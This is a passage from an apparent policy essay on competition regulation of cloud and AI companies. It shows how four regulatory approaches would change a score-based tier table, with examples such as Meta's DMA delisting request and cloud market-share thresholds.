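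The drawback of the margin is that a company whose power has really faded may keep its duties for two more years. It could ask for early release if it had sold the business that raised its score, which would also give it a reason to sell. Otherwise the exit should take effect as soon as the second low score appears, because an official who has to decide whether to give up a power over a company has little reason to hurry. In March 2024, Meta asked the Commission to remove Marketplace from the DMA's list, and it got its answer more than 13 months later, in April 2025.

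### How each of the four views would change the table

People who favour automatic tiers would rewrite the rows at 35 and 45. A legislature would draft standard access terms in advance, and they would take effect six months after the score. For the company that jumped to 46, access would begin in May 2026 instead of February 2027. But if nobody caught the mistaken 36 within those six months, rivals would already have the company's data. Supporters would probably also want smaller steps, like the narrower bands the Federal Reserve has proposed. A company might set aside 1% of its computing capacity at 35 and another 1% for every two points above that, so hiding 0.8 points with a partner would reduce the amount set aside only slightly.

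Defenders of a rebuttable presumption would change the table least. They would let a company present evidence at 25 and 45 as well as at 35, so the company that jumped to 46 could argue that its exclusive contract was about to end. The company's burden of proof should get lighter as the consequences get more severe, because a wrongly imposed freeze does more harm than an unnecessary notification. However, the company could litigate again at each tier.

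Those who would wait for proof of harm would make a finding of unlawful conduct the trigger from 35 upwards. They might keep the disclosure tier and would rely on ordinary merger law for deals. An agency could still use scores to decide where to look. The company wrongly scored at 36 would then lose almost nothing, and the company at 46 could keep growing until an agency or a rival proved a case against it.

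Advocates of separation from the start would move the structural remedy to the bottom of the table, but they would have trouble choosing a number. A limit of 25% of the cloud market would make Amazon separate its cloud business from its AI models, and a limit of 15% would add Microsoft. Google, at 14%, would fall below both limits, although it owns a large cloud business and some of the leading models. A ban on owning both businesses, which is closer to what Narechania and Sitaraman propose, would avoid this problem. If the law did use a number, a company just below it would have far more reason to move machines to a partner than the one at 34.8, because it would have to give up a whole business if it crossed the line.
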